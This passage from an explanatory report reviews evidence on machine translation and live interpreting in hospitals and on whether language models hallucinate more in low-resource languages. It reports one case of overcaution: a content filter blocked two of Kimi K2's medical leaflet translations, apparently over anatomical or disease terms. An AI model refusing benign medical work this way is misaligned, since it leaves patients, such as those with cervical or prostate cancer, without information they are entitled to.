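At 90% sentence accuracy, the formula above gives a ten-sentence instruction a 65% chance of containing at least one inaccurate sentence. Most of those inaccuracies must have been minor, because the rate of potential harm was 6% or less.

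That 6% is still hard to reconcile with the Seattle study, in which 88% of machine-translated Chinese documents had a clinically impactful error. Better software may explain part of the difference, but how each study defined a dangerous error probably matters a great deal too. The Seattle reviewers also found clinically impactful errors in 59% of the Chinese documents translated by professionals. ChatGPT-4 is very unlikely to have been ten times safer than a professional translator, so the two sets of reviewers almost certainly applied different standards. As with interpreters' errors, these rates are comparable only if each study also reports how professionals did under the same reviewers.

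In UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*, Khoong, the senior researcher on Kong's study, recommends considering machine translation for low-risk communication from English into Spanish. She does not extend this recommendation to Chinese or Russian.

Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) report the best Spanish result in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*. They developed a prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5 over several rounds, then had the model translate 100 randomly chosen instructions from a Boston emergency department. Two Spanish-speaking doctors and two certified medical interpreters reviewed the translations. They flagged one, for translating "concussion" as *conmoción cerebral*, but further review found that this is a normal Spanish term.

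None of the 100 translations was unacceptable, so the true rate is probably below about 4%. The four reviewers did not assess any professional translations for comparison, so we don't know how many of those they would have flagged. The careful prompt may also have helped, since Brewster and colleagues used a simple one to imitate a busy clinician.

Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, tested translation into three less-studied languages, Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. An emergency doctor wrote four short instructions, on abdominal pain, chest pain, a broken wrist and bleeding in pregnancy. The researchers translated them with ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in September 2024. One professional translator per language reviewed all the results.

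The reviewers found nothing potentially harmful in ChatGPT-4's translations. They found potentially harmful problems with Copilot and Google Translate, each in two of the four Albanian instructions and one of the four Portuguese. Many of the complaints concerned medical abbreviations that the software mistranslated or left unexplained. Copilot is a language-model chatbot like ChatGPT-4, so the results depended on the product as well as the type of technology.

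However, ChatGPT-4 made only 12 translations. Even if a fifth of its translations were harmful on average, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing none in 12. Overall quality scores did not differ significantly between the three tools, except in Albanian, where ChatGPT-4 scored higher than Google Translate.

None of the three tools made a harmful error in Vietnamese, a change from earlier tests. In *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate*, staff reviewed two documents that the older ChatGPT-3.5 had translated, one on care after circumcision and one on undescended testicles. Wu and colleagues reported that the error rate in Vietnamese was unacceptably high. The two studies used different texts and reviewers, so model improvement is only one possible reason for the change.

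### Letters and scan reports

Discharge instructions are fairly plain, but *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an Australian pilot study, also tested a technical text. A palliative care doctor wrote two fictional summaries, a simple one for a patient with dementia and a complex one, full of abbreviations, about a patient with leukaemia. Three language models and three conventional tools translated them into Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese, except that DeepL, one of the conventional tools, did not support Vietnamese.

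A program then measured how closely each result matched a professional translation. In Chinese, the scores fell sharply on the complex letter. Gemma-2, a Google model, dropped from 0.52 to 0.25 on one measure of shared wording, where 1 means identical. Scores fell slightly in Vietnamese, but several rose in Arabic. Li and colleagues suggest that longer, richer sentences help software work out Arabic grammar.

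Another explanation is that the agency used AI to draft the professional Arabic translation before a human revised it, so a high Arabic score may partly reflect similarities in how two AI systems word things. The agency said that humans alone produced the Chinese and Vietnamese versions. In any case, shared wording is a poor measure of danger, because a translation with one wrong dose can still score higher than a correct paraphrase.

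Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a harder kind of document in *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic*. BI-RADS is a standard scale that radiologists use to report how suspicious a breast scan looks, and each category leads to different follow-up care. A translation that changes the category, or confuses left and right, could lead a woman to miss a biopsy. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini to translate five reports into Arabic that patients could understand, and 50 radiologists rated the translations without knowing which model had written them.

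The radiologists rated Gemini 3.73 out of 5 on average, DeepSeek 3.54 and GPT-5 3.03. Only 6% of them gave GPT-5 an average of 4 or more, compared with 40% for Gemini. None of the 15 translations confused left and right, but 15 are too few to rule out an error that occurs in one report out of ten.

The radiologists scored eight qualities, including clinical safety, but their scores for all eight were closely correlated. A low safety score for GPT-5 may therefore mean only that a radiologist disliked its Arabic. The radiologists also had no professional translation to rate for comparison, so we can't tell whether 3.73 is good.

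### Languages with little data

At Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, Jue (2026) and the interpreter department ran a small test in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali. Translators received phrases translated by Google Translate and ChatGPT without the original English, much as a patient would. Both tools had produced nonsense and invented words in all three languages. The test shows that such failures happen, and not only in older neural systems, but Jue gives no error rate or model version.

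de Jesus and Nunes (2026), in *Labadain-MedQA*, had better results in Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste with few digital resources. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ten sample translations to imitate, then had it correct its own spelling using a list of rules and commonly mistaken words. Two Tetun-speaking health professionals compared 100 of its translations with a human translator's, without knowing which was which. The texts were medical questions and answers from study flashcards and patient information.

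Gemini averaged 4.18 out of 5 for medical accuracy and 3.86 for fluency, compared with 4.53 and 4.33 for the human translation. Gemini was clearly worse, but its accuracy gap was only about a third of a point, while Azure's Somali translations fell almost two points behind the professionals' for adequacy. The comparison is loose because the graders and texts differed, but it suggests that a newer model given examples and spelling rules can do reasonable work in a language with very little data. The study does not report how many of the 100 translations contained a dangerous error, and de Jesus and Nunes warn that individual errors could still mislead patients.

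### How old are the tested systems?

Most of these results come from software that has since been replaced, because research takes a long time to publish. The versions of ChatGPT that Wu and colleagues and Brewster and colleagues used are about two years old as of December 2026, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the models in the Australian pilot also date from 2024. The breast-imaging study is the most recent, with models run in February 2026, but it covers only five reports in one language.

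*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of newer models: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2, as available in late 2025. Each model translated 22 vaccine and cancer leaflets into eight languages and then back into English. A program scored how similar in meaning the returned text was to the original.

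The average score was above 0.92 out of 1 for every model. Tagalog and Haitian Creole, which the researchers class as low-resource, scored about as well as Spanish. By contrast, Anyaegbuna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT and Google Translate made significantly more clinically significant errors in Haitian Creole than in Spanish or Portuguese.

These scores cannot show that the translations are safe, though the improvement may well be real. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss an invented dose, or "take" in place of "do not take", and no bilingual reviewer read the translations. On a second measure, closeness to a professional translation, the low-resource languages scored significantly worse than the high-resource ones. The leaflets and their translations into all eight languages were also public, so the models may have seen them in training.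 But shuffling the sentences made no significant difference in 83% of model-language combinations, which suggests that the models were mostly translating rather than reproducing memorized text.

A content filter also blocked two of Kimi K2's translations, probably because of anatomical or disease terms. This kind of unhelpful abstention would mainly affect patients with conditions such as cervical or prostate cancer.

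None of these studies repeats the Seattle count on a 2026 language model, with the same reviewers also checking professional translations of the same documents. The 92% figure for Somali may be far too high for the best current models, but these studies do not establish the current rate.

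## How well do machines interpret a live consultation?

Researchers have studied live machine interpreting far less than written translation. Few have checked the accuracy of what doctors and patients hear, and most of those checks used scripts. Software did well in scripted Spanish visits. But on passages from real doctors' speech in six languages, Google Translate's voice mode made clinically significant errors a third of the time.

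### One mistake, from the microphone to the medical record

Some systems add a step to the usual chain of speech recognition, translation and synthetic voice. LingualAI, an app from the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston, uses the earlier conversation and a medical vocabulary to refine the transcript before translating it. *Listening or Reading?* (2025) explains that without such a step, a transcription error passes into the translation.

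Anisman, Pudik and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Real‐Time Translation in Rhinology*, tested live translation through Apple AirPods and Meta's smart glasses in mock visits to a nose clinic. In one error, "liver disease" became "liberty disease". Suppose a doctor asks about liver disease before recommending a painkiller, and the speech recogniser writes "liberty disease". The software then translates those words correctly and pronounces them clearly. A patient with cirrhosis, puzzled by the question, says no. The doctor hears a correctly translated "no" and believes the patient's liver is healthy.

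"Liberty disease" sounds odd enough that a patient might notice the mistake. In another error, a device missed the word "not" and reversed an instruction, producing an ordinary sentence that a patient would have no reason to question.

The mistake may then enter the medical record through an AI scribe, a program that listens to a visit and writes the notes. Hospitals are rapidly adopting these programs. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), medical students acted out five visits in English and Spanish, and the student playing the interpreter made 20 deliberate errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and another carried 12. Of the ten errors made in interpreting what patients said, the first scribe carried over eight and the second all ten.

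In one visit, the doctor asked about bright red blood and black stools, which can mean internal bleeding. The interpreter asked only about the red blood, and the patient said no. Both scribes recorded that the patient had no black stools.

A correct note can also hide an error. When the doctor said to take Tylenol every six hours, the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes recorded six, so a colleague reading them later would not know that the patient had been told to take it too often.

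### Models that work directly from sound

An end-to-end model translates speech without writing a transcript first. It can still misrecognize words, but it has no transcript to carry the error into the translation. According to *Listening or Reading?*, these models have tended to do worse than systems that transcribe speech and then translate the transcript, mostly because developers have few recordings paired with translations. Newer speech language models write a transcript but keep access to the recording while they translate, so in principle they could still recover "liver" from the sound.

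*Hearing to Translate* (2025) reports that early work suggested end-to-end models could match or beat chains, but that recent evidence is more mixed. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), the speech language model Qwen3-Omni scored 0.88 for the meaning of its translations into English, barely ahead of two chains at 0.86 and 0.85. Its voice was much more natural on translations out of English, scoring 4.3 out of 5, compared with 2.4 and 2.7 for the chains. A natural voice is easier to listen to, but it may also make a wrong translation more convincing.

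Translating directly from speech does not solve the shortage of data in smaller languages. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) tested several systems on Nigerian languages and found that, without further training, the end-to-end model SeamlessM4T left a considerable portion of its output in the source language. In a clinic, that portion would go uninterpreted.

### Google Translate against qualified interpreters

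*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compared the app with human interpreters on 14 passages of doctors' speech from recordings of real outpatient visits. The passages averaged 78.5 words and covered diagnosis, treatment and advice. In early 2026 an investigator read each passage aloud to Google Translate on an iPhone, while the interpreters translated the original recordings. The interpreters had completed a four-week course and worked locally, but none had national certification.

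Professional translators then put every translation back into English without seeing the original. Two researchers looked for discrepancies, and an experienced clinician judged which ones were clinically significant, without knowing the language or whether a machine had produced the translation. The table shows how many of 14 passages had a clinically significant error.

| Language | Google Translate | Interpreter |
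|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| All six (84 passages) | 28 (33%) | 4 (5%) |

The app left things out, mistranslated medical terms and drug names, and sometimes reversed the meaning. It translated "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" as "If you don't have a headache every morning", which could lead a patient to skip a daily medicine. It turned an explanation of autoimmune disease, in which the body attacks itself, into advice about "self-prevention".

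A consultation contains many such passages. If errors occur independently, five passages (about 400 words from the doctor) have a 54% chance of containing at least one clinically significant error in Spanish and a 99% chance in Burmese. These figures are rough, because 2 errors in 14 Spanish passages are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 43%.

Three of the interpreters' four errors were in Amharic, where the app did almost as well as the human. In the other five languages combined, the app made errors in 24 of 70 passages and the interpreters in one. Feinberg and colleagues warn that the Amharic result may reflect one interpreter's performance, a local shortage of trained people, or the back-translation.

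A weakness of the scoring was that one researcher checked the app's translations and another checked the interpreters', although the two had agreed well in a joint test on 20 passages. The clinician saw only the passages they flagged, so a stricter researcher on the app's side would have widened the gap, but this could hardly explain a sevenfold difference.

The passages came from real visits, but one investigator read them aloud to the app, with no patient interrupting and no other voices in the room. The app translated only doctors' speech.

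Google Translate's results may not apply to systems that translate with a language model. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (2026) used 20 real consultations at a hospital in Taiwan. Eight medical interpreters rated 40 selected exchanges from 0 to 5 for accuracy. The median score was 5 for ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and 2 for Google Translate. The researchers left out exchanges that all the tools had translated identically, so Google's score on a whole consultation would probably be higher.

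ChatGPT and Google Translate translated accurate written transcripts, so neither had to recognise speech. UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app that relies mainly on Google's translation technology, translated the transcripts as an assistant read them aloud. Its output was identical to Google's for 87% of the 2,450 utterances, so speech recognition seems to add few errors when someone reads clearly. The choice of translation model seems to matter more.

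### Scripted visits

*Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared the Houston app with two certified interpreters in English and Spanish. Native speakers acted out three scripted ear, nose and throat visits with 33 lines in all. Nine bilingual clinicians rated recordings of the translations from 1 to 5, without being told which were the app's.

As in the Seattle study of written instructions, the researchers used a noninferiority test, but with a margin of 0.3 points instead of 0.2. LingualAI passed on medical terms (a gap of 0.07 points), meaning (0.13) and completeness (0.14). It narrowly failed on grammar and vocabulary and clearly failed on clarity (0.50). The largest gap was 1.13 points, in fluency. The clinicians' confidence in using its translations for care was also 0.61 points lower. With a margin of 0.2, which the researchers applied to two of the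 three visits, LingualAI passed only on medical terms.

These results suggest that the app conveyed most of the content in a stilted voice. The voice may have revealed which recordings came from software and lowered the app's scores. But the raters agreed only modestly with one another, and only four of them rated the third visit. Singh and colleagues also report average scores but no count of dangerous errors.

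LingualAI took 9.7 seconds on average to deliver each message. Singh and colleagues describe this as a normal pause in conversation, but it seems longer than that. Over 33 lines, the delays add up to more than five minutes.

Anisman and colleagues counted errors using the same severity scale as the Seattle study. Across three scripted visits, the AirPods made 2 clinically significant errors in 116 Spanish sentences, and the Meta glasses made 7. In Mandarin, which the glasses did not support, the AirPods made 9 in 91 sentences. Spanish visits averaged 5.6 minutes with the AirPods, which translate while the other person is still talking, and 8.3 minutes with an interpreter. The researchers used the interpreter only to time the visits, so the study cannot show whether the devices were more or less accurate than an interpreter.

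### Why real speech is harder

Unlike actors, doctors in real consultations sometimes break off mid-sentence. One doctor in Feinberg and colleagues' recordings told a patient to control blood pressure "and can control your", stopped, and started again with "and control your lipid".

In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of system on 80 passages from English telephone conversations, translated into eight languages. False starts and self-corrections caused most of the loss in quality, while fillers such as "um" and "you know" caused little. When a system failed to preserve a disfluency, it usually left it out. Such omissions are often harmless, but if a doctor says "take two, sorry, one tablet" and the software shortens the sentence, it must drop "two" and keep "one" for the patient to get the right dose. Züfle and colleagues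 count any such omission as a loss, so their scores do not measure how dangerous the omissions are.

Accent matters as well. In *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), 174 senders read aloud short English messages about health and everyday matters. One of four systems translated each message into Portuguese, and a Portuguese speaker answered questions about it. The senders found only about half of the 1,738 translations usable, even though the researchers had removed hesitations from the scripts. White Americans rated the translations 3.87 out of 5 on average, Black Americans 3.48 and native Hindi speakers 3.35. All four systems had downloadable weights, so leading commercial ones might do better.

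The senders, who couldn't read Portuguese, rated each translation twice, before and after learning which questions the Portuguese speaker had answered wrongly. Their second ratings were lower, and the drop was twice as large for Hindi speakers as for white Americans. They had at first trusted the translations too much, as a doctor in a clinic might.

Patients' speech is probably harder to translate than doctors'. Kokorelias and colleagues cite a review that found AI was often accurate enough when translating short, simple messages from English, but made more errors in longer discussions and when translating into English. *What do the metrics mean?* (2026) describes research in which consultations through translation apps went best when people spoke fluently and plainly, in full sentences. Doctors can learn to speak this way, but a patient in severe pain may not be able to.

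### Stopping the conversation

An interpreter in the room could have asked the doctor "control your what?" or pointed out that the patient looked lost. The interpreters in Feinberg and colleagues' study worked from recordings, so they could do neither, and the LingualAI study rated each line separately. Both comparisons therefore leave out much of what interpreters contribute.

The systems in these studies mostly translate whatever they hear. Singh and colleagues propose that LingualAI hand over to an interpreter when its confidence is low, a term is ambiguous, the decision is serious or someone asks. The app is designed to do this, but their study did not test whether it does so at the right moments. To hand over in the "liberty disease" example, the app would have to detect that it might have misheard.

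Without such a warning, the clinician has to notice the problem. Clinicians who use translation apps rely on back-translation and on the patient's face and gestures, according to *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025). Feinberg and colleagues cite a study of live consultations through voice translation. Health professionals in that study felt they had achieved their goals in over 80% of visits but were satisfied with the communication in only 54%, and neither figure measures how accurate the translation was.

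Kokorelias and colleagues recommend teach-back, in which patients explain the instructions in their own words, and a rule to call an interpreter whenever understanding is in doubt. Teach-back would catch many errors, but the patient's explanation passes through the same software, so a confusing reply could mean that the patient misunderstood or that the software mistranslated.

Human interpreters can also fail in live consultations. In *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services* (Ficerai-Garland, Groves and colleagues, 2025), an intensive care doctor described telephone interpreters who were hard to hear, repeated questions and relayed answers that made no sense. The doctor had switched to Google Translate several times.

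### What patients prefer

In 2024, Ficerai-Garland and colleagues interviewed 22 clinicians and 20 parents and other caregivers, who between them spoke 11 languages. Both groups preferred human interpreters but would accept AI to fill gaps, such as at night or for a quick question to a nurse. One Pashto-speaking parent, whose daughter had severe tooth pain, had used Google Translate because no interpreter was available. A Mandarin speaker called AI "cold" and humans "warm", but thought some people might find a sensitive subject easier to discuss without a third person there.

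Most of the caregivers knew only Google Translate, so their views may not apply to newer systems. Those who spoke neither English nor Spanish gave their opinions through a telephone interpreter, which may have discouraged them from complaining about interpreters.

Mass General Brigham's *Artificial Intelligence for Language Access in Surgical Care* (2026) summarises a study published in NEJM Catalyst in March 2026. Researchers showed 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients simulated follow-up visits, some interpreted by AI and some by a person on video. The patients liked AI for routine matters because it was quick, convenient and private, but preferred the human interpreter for complex or emotional conversations. They worried that AI would miss dialect and emotion, and that video interpreting would bring technical delays and inaccuracies. Because they were watching someone else's visit, they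 might choose differently when a mistake could affect their own recovery.

### Hospitals trying the technology

Hospitals are testing these tools before much evidence exists. In June, Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* that Monash Health in Melbourne is trialling a live translation system across its hospitals and clinics, starting with ten languages. About 45% of Monash Health's patients speak a language other than English at home.

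St James's Hospital in Dublin was asking technology companies for quotations in July, according to the Carlow Nationalist's *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times* (2026). The article confirms that the hospital was looking for a tool, but not that it used one with patients. In his Irish Times column *Lost in translation*, published on 3 December, Emerson (2026) argued that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. This is opinion rather than an evaluation, and it overlooks differences between languages. The same software could work well for an emergency department in Spanish but make serious errors in Burmese.

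## Do language models hallucinate more in some languages than in others?

Several studies have found that language models hallucinate more when they answer questions in languages with little data, just as machine translation made far more serious errors in Somali and Burmese than in Spanish. But the broadest study, which covers 30 languages, found no link between a language's resources and its hallucination rate. The rate was lowest in Sindhi, a language of Pakistan and India with about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, and highest in Hebrew.

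### Studies that found a gap

In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) tested five models on 1,000 questions each in English, German, Danish and Icelandic. Each question came with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, so the models did not have to answer from memory. A separate program, the detector, marked every token (a word or part of a word) that the passage did not support. The table shows the share of answers with at least one marked token. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

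| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

Every model did best in English and worst in Icelandic. However, Thoresen and Smart warn that the detector may raise more false alarms in languages with less data, and their reported accuracy of about 90% is for Danish and German. False alarms are unlikely to explain the smallest model's result. The detector flagged 60% of that model's Icelandic answers but only 18% of the best model's, so if false alarms were about equally common for every model, they could account for at most 18 of those 60 points. They could explain much of the gap between the best model's 18% in Icelandic and its 1% in English.

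Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, tested longer answers by asking six models for biographies of 485 well-known people in 19 languages. A small language model split each biography into single claims, such as a date of birth, and checked each against the person's Wikipedia article. The score is the share of claims that the article supports, with a penalty for biographies of ten claims or fewer.

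| Language of the biography | Request in English, checked against English Wikipedia | Request in the same language, checked against English Wikipedia | Request in the same language, checked against that language's Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74% | 72% | 70% |
| High-resource (such as Spanish) | 70% | 69% | 59% |
| Medium-resource (such as Hindi) | 65% | 61% | 48% |
| Low-resource (such as Swahili) | 57% | 48% | 44% |

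Languages with fewer resources score lower in all three columns, but the size of the gap depends on the reference. The last two columns score the same biographies. Medium-resource languages trail English by about 10 points when the reference is English Wikipedia and by about 22 points when it is their own Wikipedias. Smaller Wikipedias have shorter articles, and a true claim counts against the model if the article leaves it out. The checking model also had to read all 19 languages in the last column, while it read English translations in the other two.

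Length may matter too. The biographies averaged 79 to 103 claims in English but only 34 to 53 in the low-resource languages. More of the biographies in low-resource languages were probably short enough to incur the penalty, which would make some brief answers look false.

The gaps between languages are largest for very short answers. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026), four models answered one-line questions, such as what a place's capital is. They were right about 77% of the time in English, 64% in German, 32% in Hindi, 28% in Bengali and 25% in Urdu (calculated from the published figures).

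The scoring program accepted an answer only if it contained the expected name, so it rejected some correct answers with unusual spellings. When people checked a sample, they agreed with the program more than 95% of the time in English and more than 88% in the other languages. That difference is much too small to explain a drop from 77% to 25%. Scores on multiple-choice science questions fell less, from 61% in English to about 42% in Hindi, partly because random guessing gets one in four right.

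### The study that found none

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 11 models in 30 languages. The models had downloadable weights and 2 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions from Wikipedia articles in those languages, and the models answered them at length without seeing the articles. A detector compared each answer with the article and marked the tokens it classified as hallucinated.

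On average, the models hallucinated 7% to 12% of tokens, depending on the model. The average by language was 5.83% in Sindhi and 16.81% in Hebrew. The rates did not correlate with how much text each language has on the web or how many articles its Wikipedia has.

These rates are estimates, because the detector makes two kinds of mistakes. Its precision is the share of marked tokens that really are hallucinated. Its recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that it marks. The formula corrects for both:

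rate = (precision × detected tokens) / (recall × all tokens)

If a model writes 10,000 tokens and the detector marks 600 as hallucinated with a precision of 0.8, 480 of the marked tokens are real hallucinations. If the detector's recall is 0.5, those 480 are half of all the hallucinated tokens, so the total is 960, or 9.6% of the text.

The correction works only if the precision and recall are right for each language. In the three invented cases below, the detector marks 600 of 10,000 tokens with a precision of 0.8.

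| | True rate | True recall | Recall used in the formula | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 6% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 6% |
| Language B | 6% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.6% |
| Language C | 9.6% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6% |

Models hallucinate equally often in languages A and B, but using the wrong recall for B makes the rates appear to differ. They hallucinate more in language C than in A, a difference that is hidden when the wrong recall is used for C.

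The Hebrew result depends heavily on this correction. On the test data, the detector's recall was 33% in Hebrew and 69% in Sindhi, while its precision was about 82% or 83% in both. The formula therefore multiplies the Hebrew count by about 2.5 and the Sindhi count by about 1.2. The corrected rates imply that the detector marked roughly 6.7% of Hebrew tokens and 4.9% of Sindhi ones. With the Sindhi recall, the Hebrew rate would have been about 8% instead of nearly 17%.

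If the detector does miss two-thirds of Hebrew hallucinations, the higher figure is right. But for most languages, the team measured recall on errors GPT-4 had planted in its own answers, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones models make naturally. Human annotators who reviewed such answers in five languages judged nearly half of the errors they marked unlikely to fool a reader.

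In those five languages (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish), the detector's recall and precision were both lower against the annotators' labels than against GPT-4's, so the two changes partly cancel in the formula. Using the human labels would still cut the German estimates by about a quarter and raise the Arabic ones by about a tenth, enough to reverse the order of two languages with similar rates. As ul Islam and colleagues point out, the two sets of estimates are strongly correlated (r = 0.83). But all five languages are high-resource, so the correlation is little evidence that the estimate for Sindhi is reliable.

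### Why the results conflict

The 30 languages leave out those most likely to show a gap. According to ul Islam and colleagues, even GPT-4 and Gemini wrote Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil too poorly to generate the test material. The lack of correlation therefore applies only to languages that GPT-4 could write reasonably well.

The questions also differed between languages because they came from each language's own Wikipedia, so Sindhi may have had easier questions than Hebrew. Datta and colleagues asked the same questions in every language, and Chataigner and colleagues asked about the same 485 people. Both found a gap, so at least the open models of 2024 and 2025 were probably less reliable on facts in lower-resource languages.

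Studies also differ in what they count. A 200-token answer with 10 wrong tokens has a lower hallucination rate (5%) than a 50-token answer with 3 wrong tokens (6%), even though it contains more false material. ul Islam and colleagues found that models wrote longer answers in high-resource languages and so produced more hallucinated tokens in total, but not at a higher rate. Their rate also does not measure whether an answer was useful. In a sample of 60 German and Arabic answers from one model, the model said "I don't know" in 5% and repeated itself in 10%.

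In one-line answers, a wrong name is usually the whole answer. The Cogito-Qwen-32B model had a hallucination rate of 18% in Icelandic whether Thoresen and Smart counted tokens or answers, which suggests that the detector usually rejected either all of an answer or none of it. Models also tend to split words in lower-resource languages into more tokens, so one wrong name can count as several hallucinated tokens.

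The accuracy of hallucination detectors also varies by language. Datta and colleagues trained detectors on the models' internal signals and scored them on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. On questions about capitals, one type of detector trained on English averaged about 80 in English but only about 52 to 56 in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Training on examples in those languages restored most of the performance. A study that uses an English-trained detector for other languages may therefore identify hallucinations little better than chance.

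Even training in the right language may not be enough when a model has little grasp of it. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports that its detector did almost as well in French as in English but did worst in Amharic, a language in which the underlying models had little factual knowledge. *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify planted errors in English, Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, and found that they did best in English and worst in Hindi. This test measures how well models detect hallucinations, not how often they produce them.

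Some studies use "hallucination" to mean something other than inventing facts. *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* (Das, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) counts irrelevant replies in casual chat. When a speaker asked in Hindi how old someone's children were, GPT-3.5 replied that it would be happy to help answer the question, which is a bad reply but contains no invented fact. The paper also classes Mandarin as a low-resource language, although it attributes the good results in Mandarin to the large amount of training data available.

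Model size also affects the comparison. In the Icelandic tests, the gap between English and Icelandic was 53 points for the smallest model and 16 for the largest. ul Islam and colleagues found that models of 7 to 9 billion parameters hallucinated less overall than those of up to 3 billion. Neither study can show how much of the gap remains in far larger models.

### Why these are not rates of harm

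A hallucination rate counts every error equally, however harmful it is. If a 300-token answer about a medicine is correct except for one token that turns 5 mg into 50 mg, its rate is 0.3%. If nine tokens are wrong in an equally long answer about a medieval king, the rate is nine times as high, but the errors would hurt nobody.

The questions in these studies are mostly about encyclopedia subjects, and their detectors flag unsupported statements whether or not they are dangerous. The detector that ul Islam and colleagues trained also flags opinions, such as "Chocolate is the best flavor", which their instructions to annotators give as an example of a subjective error. Leaving out a warning does not count as a hallucination, even if the omission could kill someone. Estimating harm would require questions that patients or legal clients actually ask, and experts to judge what could happen if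 someone acted on the answers.

### Possible causes

The simplest explanation is that models are trained on too little text in some languages. With less training data, a model has less basis for preferring one next token over another. Datta and colleagues measured how widely models spread their probabilities across the options using entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one option. For one Mistral model answering questions about capitals, entropy was 0.325 in English and 1.762 in Urdu, roughly the difference between one clearly favoured option and several plausible ones.

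Tokenization, which splits text into the units a model processes, may make this worse. It splits Bengali and Urdu into more tokens than English, and many of these tokens appear less often in the training data. Datta and colleagues found lower accuracy in languages that are tokenized less efficiently, but these languages also have less training data, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

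Sometimes a model has learned a fact but cannot retrieve it in another language. Asked for the capital of Irion County in Texas, Llama-70B correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but it answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali. More training text about Texas would not necessarily fix this, because the model already had the answer.

The biography study had a similar result. For biographies in low-resource languages, English Wikipedia supported 57% of claims when the request was in English and 48% when it was in the language of the biography. The models may have retrieved more facts when asked in English, or understood the request better. This gives developers a reason to try having a model reason in English and translate the answer, although the translation could introduce errors.

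Models can also answer in the wrong language. Chataigner and colleagues first asked the Llama models for biographies in each language without specifying which language to answer in. Only 22% of the answers passed basic checks, because the models often replied in a different language from the request. Adding an instruction such as "en Français" raised this to 88%, but the models still rarely wrote in Javanese or Malay. The researchers removed answers in the wrong language before scoring the rest, so the published scores understate how often a Javanese speaker would get an unusable answer.

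Supporting more languages may itself make a model hallucinate more. Ul Islam and colleagues found that models with more officially supported languages tended to hallucinate more (r = 0.88), and that the difference in hallucination between small and large models was greater when they supported more languages. A small model may have too little capacity for all of them. But the correlation is barely significant and is based on only a few model families, which also differ in their training data and design.

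### Hallucination in translation

*Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a widely reported study from Tianjin University and the Chinese company Alibaba, tested 17 language models on translation. Sixteen of them hallucinated in roughly 33% to 58% of translations, and the other in 84%. The study seems to show that hallucination is more common in translation than in open questions, although it should be rarer because translation gives the model a text to follow.

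These rates are so high because the researchers chose sentences that had already caused hallucinations. They had four commercial models translate each of about 4 million English sentences, producing about 16 million translations. Three other models checked the translations for hallucinations. Professional linguists then reviewed those that at least two of the three had flagged and kept 5,435, or about one in every 3,000 translations.

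The 17 models translated only the English sentences behind those 5,435 failures, so GPT-4o-mini's 33% is its rate on sentences that at least one of four models, including GPT-4o-mini itself, had already failed on. In the full collection, the rate was highest for texts of under 50 characters, at about 0.24%. A clinic that expected a third of its translations to contain hallucinations would overestimate the rate more than a hundredfold, at least for this kind of text.

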